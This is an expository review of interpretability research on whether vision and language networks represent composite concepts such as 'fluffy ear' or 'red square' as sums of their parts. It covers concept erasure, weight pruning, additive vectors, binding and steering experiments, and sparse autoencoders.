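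The composites are also simpler than a fluffy ear. A dax is anything that has all three constituents. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their test doesn't cover composites whose parts must be related in a particular way, and none of their classes depends on which of two objects has the fuzzy edge.

### Do the constituents come first?

A network might compute the constituents in its early layers, combine them into "dax", and pass only "dax" to its output. Erasing the layout from the output would then be too late to affect "dax". Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs of this by training probes for the constituents and for the classes at each layer.

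The classes became readable only after their constituents did. For most models, a probe trained directly on the classes did about as well as the combined answers of the constituent probes, though often slightly better. For example, if the probes at some layer are right about layout, shape and stroke in 80, 80 and 90 per cent of pictures, and their mistakes are independent, combining their answers should give the right class in about 58 per cent.

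I don't find the order very informative, because almost any network would show something like it. Naming the class correctly requires getting the layout, the shape and the stroke right, so it is harder than getting any one of them right. A network that detected each class directly would probably show the same order.

Comparing individual mistakes is a stricter test. If the network computes "dax" from "oval", then whenever the probes mistake an oval for a rectangle, the class probe should answer "blick". The researchers measured the agreement between the two kinds of answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In most models, the probes were wrong about equally often but on different pictures, so agreement was low until the final layer. The vision transformer from CLIP was a possible exception.

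Lovering and Pavlick rightly call this apparent evidence against the idea inconclusive. If a layer doesn't yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, both probes' predictions will be close to chance, so they will often disagree even if they use the same unclear signal.

### Why might the composite survive?

Apart from the order of the layers, three things could explain why the classifier still distinguished a dax from a slup. "Dax" may have its own representation, the classifier may use another copy of "horizontal", or the erasure may have been incomplete.

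A small example shows how a composite with its own representation could produce the result. Imagine a layer with 18 numbers, one for each class. A dax sets the "dax" number to 1 and the others to 0. A linear probe can read "horizontal" from this layer by adding up the numbers for the six horizontal classes, and it can read the other layouts in the same way. To erase the layout, we have to make all three totals zero. For a dax, the smallest edit that does this subtracts 1/6 from each of the six horizontal numbers:

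| Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dax | 1 | 5/6 |
| The other five horizontal classes | 0 | −1/6 |
| The twelve remaining classes | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe trained on the edited numbers can't learn the layout, because the average is now the same for all three layouts. The probes for shape and stroke still work. But the "dax" number is still the largest, so the classifier still outputs "dax". This layer would pass the modularity test and fail the causal test, as the real models did. Yet it doesn't represent the constituents separately, and the probe computes "horizontal" from the composites.

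The reuse test counts against this as a full explanation. A probe trained without blicks could not match the "blick" number to a layout, so it would perform at chance on them. The real probes did much better than chance on classes left out of their training. A mixture is still possible, with some numbers representing constituents and others whole classes, especially in the encoders trained from scratch.

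The other two explanations are nearly the same in this experiment. The classifier's only input is the encoder's output, so any second copy of "horizontal" must be there too, and a more thorough erasure would have removed it. Lovering and Pavlick report their main results after a single round of nullspace projection, which removes only the most prominent direction. The word vectors described earlier needed 35 rounds before a linear classifier could no longer detect gender in them. Incomplete erasure therefore seems to me the most likely explanation, at least for the pretrained encoders.

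Spare copies of a concept are common. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a unit in a language model that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Switching off that unit's output hardly changed the model's predictions, but removing the whole direction for the distinction from the layer's output harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Testing only the unit would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use the distinction.

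### What result would separate the explanations?

Repeating the test with LEACE would improve it, because LEACE makes a concept undetectable to any linear probe with a single small change. Since the 18 classes are equally common, this should do little damage to shape and stroke. If the classifier then confused daxes with slups but not with blicks, incomplete erasure would explain the original result. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

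Better erasure also has a limit. Every dax has a horizontal layout, so removing every trace of the layout from a layer that already identifies daxes would also remove "dax". The composite would then fail even in the imaginary layer with one number per class, where it doesn't depend on the constituents. The edit therefore has to come before the network identifies the class.

Swapping would also be more informative than erasing. We could copy the layout from a picture of a slup into the early activations for a dax. A network that computes the class from its constituents should then classify the picture as a slup, because a dax's shape and stroke combined with a slup's layout make a slup. General damage to the network could cause errors, but would be unlikely to produce this particular error repeatedly.

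If the answer stays "dax", we need to know whether the swap left some of the old layout behind. A new probe, flexible enough to find information that a linear one would miss, can check this. Training it on 15 of the classes and testing it on the other three makes it possible to tell a leftover constituent from a composite:

| Explanation | Can the new probe still find the old layout? | Answer after the swap |
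|---|---|---|
| The edit missed part of the constituent | Yes, even in classes it has never seen | Dax |
| The composite has its own representation | Only in classes it has seen | Dax |
| The network builds the composite from the constituent | No | Slup |

In practice, the results would probably include some answers of each kind. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also points out that the usual score for such swaps compares only the final outputs, not the intermediate variables. It would help to train a probe for the classes at a later layer and check that its prediction also changes from "dax" to "slup".

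### Removing the part that detects "inside"

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) got a more positive answer using a different method. They looked for constituents in a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than in its activations. They also trained most of their networks on the composite from the start.

Their networks saw four pictures at a time, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results, or by comparing each picture with a stored template of the whole arrangement.

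The researchers trained a network until it was almost always right. They froze its weights and searched for a small subset that could detect "inside" by itself while ignoring "touching". Then they removed this subset from the full network and tested what was left on two kinds of problem. In the first, the odd picture had shapes that touched, but neither was inside the other. In the second, it had one shape inside another, but they didn't touch.

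If the network uses a template for the whole arrangement, removing part of the network should harm performance on both kinds of problem equally. If it has separate detectors, the removal should mainly harm performance on problems that depend on "inside". Lepori and colleagues ran the same test with "touching", with rules about the number of shapes, and with a small language model that had to spot sentences whose verb didn't agree with the subject.

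The results mostly pointed towards separate detectors. In some combinations of network and task, each constituent had its own set of weights, and removing one set largely spared the other constituent. Other combinations gave mixed results. For example, when the rule combined number with touching, one type of image network had a compact detector for touching, but its handling of number was spread out. Three of the result patterns, including this one for number, did not differ significantly from those of a network with random weights. Pretraining made the separation more reliable for the language model but not for the image networks.

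Removing a constituent harmed the composite judgement, mostly in the cases where that constituent matters. Lovering and Pavlick had looked for this kind of dependence and not found it. The removal is stronger evidence than finding the small set of weights, because a search over millions of weights can put together a detector that the full network never used. The comparison with random networks partly guards against this.

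Removing weights is a crude intervention that may push the network into states that never arise naturally. The uneven harm in the experiments by Lepori and colleagues partly addresses this concern, since general disruption should affect both constituents. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the risk by replacing each unit's activation with its activation on a different input. Researchers also have to decide beforehand which constituents to look for, so a network that had divided the task in some other way could look as if it hadn't divided it at all.

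The two studies are compatible. The networks that had to spot the odd picture out had learned the composite rule, and the researchers could remove weights from most of their layers. Most of the encoders in the earlier study had never learned the composite, and the researchers erased its constituents only from the final output.

### Newer evidence that one concept feeds another

Recent work on larger models has found effects of one concept on another, though not yet for a composite like the fluffy ear. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that takes pictures and text identified something in a picture, such as a country. The researchers edited the activations associated with the country and asked for its capital. With some edits, the answer about the capital also changed. The model therefore uses its representation of the country to work out the capital. But a capital isn't a composite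 that has the country as a constituent, and the effect depended on which directions the researchers edited and how.

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) addresses composites more directly, although it studies language models and uses no images. The prompts combine three items, A, B and C, from cyclic sets, like the days of the week. The researchers split the activations into parts that reflect particular pairs of items and a part that reflects all three together, then subtracted one part at a time at different layers. In every model and every kind of prompt, removing the part for A and B affected the answers at earlier layers than removing the three-way part did. Removing the three-way part near the final layer reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing the part for A and C or the part for B and C made little difference at any layer.

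We would expect this order if the models first combine A with B and then combine the result with C. The order alone doesn't prove that they do, since a model could compute the pair and the triple separately and finish the pair sooner. To test this, one could remove the part for A and B in the early layers and measure whether the three-way part shrinks in the later layers.

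## Do the vectors for "fluffy" and "ear" add up to "fluffy ear"?

The simplest way for a network to build "fluffy ear" would be to add its vectors for "fluffy" and "ear". Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call the vectors for two concepts compositional if

vector for both = w₁ × (vector for the first) + w₂ × (vector for the second)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are positive. For example, take a layer with three numbers, in which "fluffy" is (1, 0, 0) and "ear" is (0, 1, 0). If the vector for "fluffy ear" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is additive, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If it is (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), it isn't, because no sum of the two vectors can produce the third number. That number belongs to the combination alone.

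When the vectors add up, so do the scores. In the first case, a picture's score for "fluffy ear" is 0.6 times its score for "fluffy" plus 0.8 times its score for "ear". A picture that scores 1 on both gets 1.4, while one with only an ear gets 0.8 and one with only fluff gets 0.6, so a cut-off at 1 works as a logical "and". But a very fluffy sheep with hidden ears might score 3 on "fluffy" and 0 on "ear", which gives it 1.8 and puts it above the cut-off. The cut-off works as an "and" only while each concept's score stays within a narrow range.

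### Small white birds

Stein and colleagues begin with an example in which two concept vectors do not add up to the combined concept. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to CLIP's activations for photographs of birds. One direction picked out white birds and another picked out small birds, but the photographs that best matched their sum did not show small white birds.

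The fault could lie with CLIP or with the method of finding the vectors. To find out which, Stein and colleagues used labelled data: drawn objects in three colours and three shapes, birds in three colours and three sizes, and true or false statements on three topics. For the statements, they used a language model. They averaged the activations for each labelled concept to get a reference vector. Then they trained a linear model to recognise each composite using only its constituents' scores. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 when all examples of the composite rank above all the rest.

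| Source of the vectors | Drawn objects | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from labels | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal components | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Their own method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The labelled averages do best everywhere, so the activations hold more additive structure than the automatic methods recover. The paper's own method builds on a pattern in the labelled vectors. The vectors for colours were nearly at right angles to those for shapes, but not to each other. The method looks for a few directions in which the pictures fall into tight clusters, such as one cluster per colour, and uses the cluster centres as concept vectors. It then removes those directions from the activations and searches again, so the next vectors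 it finds are at right angles to the colours.

This recovers single concepts well. The average cosine with the labelled vectors was 0.992 for the drawn objects, compared with 0.745 for the best alternative, and 0.770 for the birds, compared with 0.719. It helps less with composites. In the table, the new method scores highest only on the drawn objects, where principal components come close. On birds, where the opening example failed, principal components do slightly better.

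Stein and colleagues also prove that in a space with many dimensions, the vectors for colours and shapes should be at nearly right angles to each other. But they assume that the vectors for the composites are random. A network that gave "red sphere" a vector unrelated to those for "red cube" and "blue sphere" would produce the same angles, so the angles are weak evidence of whether a network builds composites from parts.

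A small set of composites can also look additive by chance. Three colours and three shapes make nine composites. Even if the nine vectors were unrelated, the best-fitting sums of a colour vector and a shape vector would account for about half of the variation among them. This is because, once the average of the nine is subtracted, the fit can adjust four independent vectors to match only eight independent differences.

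Even in language, some composites aren't sums of their parts. Stein and colleagues give "hot dog" as an example, and note that their flat lists of concepts can't distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)".

### Must a network that generalises add its concepts?

There is a theoretical argument for expecting concept vectors to add up. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what structure a network's activations must have if it can recognise familiar concepts in combinations it has never seen.

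They consider a fixed network topped with a linear classifier for each concept, and set three requirements. The classifiers must be able to represent every combination of concepts. After training on some of the combinations, they must classify all combinations correctly. Training on a different permitted set of combinations must give exactly the same probabilities. The theorem covers concepts that are either present or absent, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted training sets contain either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus one variation for each concept.

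Under these conditions, the activations for any picture are a sum with one vector per concept. The change that switches one concept on is also at right angles to the change that switches on any other. For "fluffy" and "ear", the four kinds of picture must sit at the corners of a rectangle:

(fluff and ear) = (fluff only) + (ear only) − (neither)

To see where the right angles come from, suppose the four kinds of picture form a slightly tilted parallelogram instead. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. If we train on three of the four pictures, we can calculate this boundary exactly. The last two columns give the resulting scores for "fluffy", where a positive score means "yes".

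| Picture | Activations | Trained without "both" | Trained without "ear only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Ear only | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.62 |
| Fluff only | (0.2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1.2, 1) | 1 | 1.38 |

Because of the tilt, the scores depend on which picture was missing, so the third requirement isn't met. In a rectangle, the two columns would be identical.

The network in this example generalises perfectly without right angles. Whichever three pictures we choose, the classifiers for "fluffy" and "ear" are right about all four. If we moved one corner a little, the vectors would no longer add up either, but the answers would still be correct. The word "requires" in the paper's title therefore depends on the strict condition that the probabilities be identical, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. They also prove the converse, that vectors which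 add up at right angles are enough for generalisation in the same setting.

They then measured how closely real image networks match the theorem. They averaged the activations for each concept value, added up the averages that apply to each picture, and calculated how much of the variation these sums explain. For networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, the share was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Current networks are therefore partly additive, but the sums leave much of the variation unexplained, even after the researchers discarded everything that the concept classifiers don't use.

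Among networks trained on a tenth of the combinations, those with more additive activations were more accurate on new combinations. That fits the theory, but a generally better network might do better on both measures without one causing the other.

### Adding concepts to generated pictures

Researchers had already tried adding concepts in networks that make pictures. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a scene. They changed the numbers along 1,280 directions and asked people to describe what changed in the picture. A regression then assigned a direction to each word, on the assumption that

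direction for "tall red building" ≈ "tall" + "red" + "building"

They call this a simplification, since "red" means a different colour in "red hair" and "red brick".

The researchers combined two concepts by averaging their directions. Participants saw four altered pictures and had to choose the one that showed both concepts. They were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They did about as well with pairs of words that had never appeared together in a description.

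This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three wrong pictures each contained one of the right concepts. If a participant could see only one of the two concepts, two pictures would fit equally well, and guessing between them would be right half the time. In a successful example, Schwettmann and colleagues added "purple" and "people" to an outdoor market. The result was a purple market full of people rather than a market full of purple people, and the sum doesn't specify which it should be.

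### Why a sum loses the binding

A picture with two objects makes the problem plain. If "red square" is red + square and "green circle" is green + circle, then

red + square + green + circle = red + circle + green + square

The left side describes a red square beside a green circle, and the right side a red circle beside a green square. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the two pictures get the same vector. A cat with fluffy ears and a smooth tail also gets the same vector as a cat with smooth ears and a fluffy tail.

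The loss comes from additivity. If the vector for "red square" had an extra component of its own, like the third number in (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), the two sums could differ. But a network that relied on such components would need one for every combination. Six colours and six shapes need 12 vectors if they add up, and 36 if every combination has its own. So additivity, which Uselis and colleagues associate with generalisation, also makes binding hard. They acknowledge that their lists of concepts don't record which attribute belongs to which object.

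A network can add concepts and still keep the binding. Smolensky's method does this by multiplying each property by a role before adding. A vision transformer can instead keep separate sums in separate tokens. The patches that show the ear could hold fluffy + ear, and those that show the tail could hold smooth + tail. The binding is then stored by location and is lost only if a later step averages over the whole picture.

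### Looking up a colour by its position

At least one vision-language model appears to use location in this way. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of six coloured shapes in a grid and a caption describing five of them, and had it describe the sixth. At the last word before the answer, the activations around layers 19 and 20 mostly reflected the sixth object's location. From about layer 23, they reflected its colour and shape. The model seems to identify the object's location first and then use it to retrieve the colour and shape.

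To test this, Assouel and colleagues used pictures of four objects with different colours and shapes, and asked the model for the colour of one, say the square. In a transformer, a token gathers information from other tokens by comparing its query with each one's key, which acts as a label. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to the keys for the square's patches and subtracted it from those for another object, say the circle. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the circle's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

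The edit is informative because it contains no colour. It changes only where the model attends, and the colour in the answer changes as a result. It is unclear why the same swap was far less effective when applied to every layer.

The position signal was weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, and the model made more mistakes. With nine objects, it described the missing object correctly in 99 per cent of pictures with very different objects and 89 per cent of pictures with similar ones. With 16 objects, the figures were 79 and 59 per cent. The researchers then replaced the activations at layer 18 for the similar objects with an average from the easier pictures in which the answer was at the same place. Accuracy rose to 94 per cent with nine objects and 70 per cent with 16, closing about half of the gap in each case.

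Assouel and colleagues take this as causal evidence that poor position signals contribute to the errors. But the replacement also gives the model the location of the right answer, so an improvement isn't surprising. Half of the gap remained, which may be the more interesting result. Even with a clear signal for the right place, the model often described the wrong object.

Models probably don't use position alone. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) distinguishes retrieving an item by its place in a sequence from retrieving it by matching its content. It finds that training on images shifts models towards matching content, and that large vision-language models rely on content matching more than their text-only counterparts do.

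A model that looks things up by position could recognise a fluffy ear without a vector for "fluffy ear". It could find the ear and then read the texture there, so "ear" and "fluffy" would affect the answer at different steps. But the evidence so far comes from separate shapes on a grid, and it may not apply to a cat's head, where the parts are much closer together.

### Turning a red square into a blue triangle

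Other researchers have changed composites directly. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes in three vision-language models. They drew each composite alone on a white background in 81 positions, giving 2,916 pictures. For each composite, they averaged the activations of the relevant patches, subtracted the overall average, and scaled the result to length 1. They call this the class average, or centroid.

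They also trained probes to detect each composite in pictures with many objects. They got a third set of vectors by projecting the probes' vectors onto the ten directions in which those vectors varied most. An additive arrangement needs ten directions, five for the colours and five for the shapes.

To steer the model from composite A to composite B, they changed every token h of the picture to

h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B

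This removes the token's component along A's vector and adds the same amount along B's. The edit takes place where the vision part of the model passes the picture to the language part.

The picture contained A and a third object, C, but not B. The model's answers about all three had to be correct before the edit. Afterwards, they had to indicate that B was present, A was absent and C was still there. The table shows how often this worked, and includes results for a simpler kind of probe that averages over all the tokens.

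| Vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Flattened probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Class average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Averaging probe | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Flattened averaging probe | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |

The plain probes detected the composites in new pictures with 98.0 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, but their vectors almost never changed the answers as intended. The averaging probes were much less accurate, at 73 to 89 per cent, but their vectors steered the answers better in all three models. For these models, a probe's accuracy at detecting a composite is a very poor guide to whether its vector can control the answer.

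Savietto and colleagues had similar success with single colours. They took vectors from drawn shapes and used them on 60 photographs, for instance to make Qwen describe a red rose as blue. Colour vectors computed as class averages worked in 84.7 to 95.7 per cent of attempts. Shapes were harder to change, with success rates of 19.7 per cent for Qwen, 1.1 per cent for InternVL and 25.8 per cent for Gemma.

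### Is "red square" made from "red" and "square"?

The vectors for two composites are more similar if the composites share a colour or a shape, and it hardly matters which colour or shape. We would expect this pattern if each composite's vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. But the pattern appeared with every method of finding the vectors, including the plain probes, whose vectors failed to steer the model. An additive pattern among vectors therefore doesn't show that the model uses them.

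The class averages did steer the models, so the case for them is better. From their success, Savietto and colleagues infer that the models bind colours to shapes by addition. This doesn't follow. The "red square" vector came from pictures of red squares, so it contains whatever the model represents about red squares, including anything specific to that combination. Averaging many pictures of red squares is also a different operation from adding "red" to "square". The steering shows that the composite can affect the answer, but not that the model computed it from "red" and "square". (The usual doubts about steering apply as well.)

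The choice of test objects hid a difference that could have been informative. Suppose that the vectors for the colours and shapes all have length 1 and are at right angles, and that "red square" is simply their sum, scaled to length 1. Steering from "red square" to "blue triangle" then turns red + square into blue + triangle, as intended. But a red circle in the same picture would change too:

red + circle → ½ red + ½ blue + circle − ½ square + ½ triangle

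If the vector stood for the combination alone, the circle would stay red. Savietto and colleagues made sure that A, B and C had three different colours and three different shapes, so C couldn't show whether this was true. But most of their pictures contained other objects that shared A's colour or shape, and they could have asked the model about those.

A further test would build the "red square" vector without any red squares. One could average the representations of red objects of other shapes, average those of squares of other colours, and steer with the sum. If this worked as well as the original vector, the part of the composite that affects the answer would be additive. The test would not show how the vision encoder produced that part, because the edit comes after the encoder has finished. Savietto and colleagues say that they describe what the representations look like, not how the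 model computes them.

### More similar vectors, more mistakes

If composites overlap, the models should confuse them. Savietto and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether a particular composite, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 other shapes. They grouped the pictures by how similar the target's vector was to the closest vector among the other objects. Across the groups, accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

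When similar objects were present, the models missed hearts and also reported ones that weren't there. A purple star and a blue heart together contain both terms in the sum for "purple heart", so an additive code predicts this false alarm. People make similar errors, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions, when they can't attend to every object.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. Grouping the pictures strengthens them by removing most of the variation between individual answers. Also, similarity depends mainly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape, so the result might show only that shared features cause confusion. One could test this by comparing only objects that share a colour with the target and seeing whether the remaining differences in similarity still predict errors.

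A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares best matched a target colour. The similarity between colour vectors predicted the models' confidence with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel, so the vectors carry information about the models that the colours themselves don't. But the vectors predicted which square a model would choose only about as well as the colour wheel did, with around 70 to 75 per cent accuracy.

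### Describing a neuron with "and", "or" and "not"

A composite might also have its own neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas to describe what single neurons detect in a network that recognises scenes. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they marked the picture regions where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent and looked for a formula that marks the same pixels, such as "(water or river) and not blue".

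Their measure of fit is the overlap:

overlap = pixels in both the neuron's region and the formula's / pixels in either

Because the comparison is pixel by pixel, "fluffy and ear" would be true only at pixels that are both fluffy and part of an ear. Such a formula describes a fluffy ear rather than any picture that contains both fluff and an ear.

One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the overlap to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all 512 neurons, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable because longer formulas can fit more patterns. Even the longer formulas leave about nine-tenths of the marked pixels unmatched.

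Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 78 grouped several concepts into something more general, such as towers or bathrooms. Only 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, in the form "one thing and not another". A neuron for "fluffy ear" would also have to narrow a concept, so this layer offers few comparable examples. However, the network was trained only to recognise scenes, a task for which the difference between fluffy and smooth ears matters little.

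The list of labels limits what a formula can express. One neuron's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape" because the neuron detected vertical rails and the dataset had no label for them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses another model to label the pictures, so users can add concepts. The original search can also miss better formulas, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that always finds the best one. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) note that the earlier formulas cover only the strongest responses, and they fit separate formulas to weaker ones.

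Even the best formula describes only when a neuron responds, not how the network computes the response. A neuron that fits "fluffy and ear" perfectly might receive no input from any neuron for "fluffy" or "ear". Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof, though they ran a small causal test by editing pictures. One neuron that supported the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue, and when they made the water blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". That supports a link between the colour of the water and the answer, but editing the picture could have changed the answer through other neurons.

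### One feature or two?

One could test whether a network stores "fluffy ear" as one thing or two by training a sparse autoencoder and checking whether a fluffy ear activates one or two of its learned directions, usually called features. However, the training procedure influences the result.

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations, and a common kind also has a penalty equal to the total strength of its active features. Suppose the activations for a purple square are the sum of a "purple" vector and a "square" vector, each of length 1 and at right angles. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along the diagonal reproduces the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The single feature therefore has the lower penalty, even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

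*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with two colours and two shapes. The autoencoders mostly learned the four colour-shape pairs instead of the four separate concepts. A reader commented that colour and shape always had equal strength in the first dataset, so the pairs were the natural units, and Anders agreed. In a second dataset, where the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly. The reader's explanation was that the data still varied most along the diagonals. The experiment used only two dimensions and four concepts, so it shows that an autoencoder can merge concepts, but not how often this happens in large networks.

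Autoencoders also have the earlier problem with concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied how a language model's features change when a sentence adds a property to an object, as when "This is a shovel" becomes "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if the features were a simple list of concepts, "yellow" should add some features and remove none. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently large autoencoders behaved this way. To test real models, the researchers took 200 nouns, added up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which features were active at the noun.

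The changes in the active features didn't match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside idealised settings, features don't simply add up when concepts are combined. Some autoencoders couldn't have passed the test because they allow only a fixed number of active features, so each new one must replace an old one.

But losing a feature doesn't always mean losing part of the concept. A feature that responds to a noun directly after "a" would be active for "a shovel" and inactive for "a yellow shovel", although nothing about the shovel has changed. Testing whether a missing feature matters would require restoring it and checking whether the model's answers about the shovel change.
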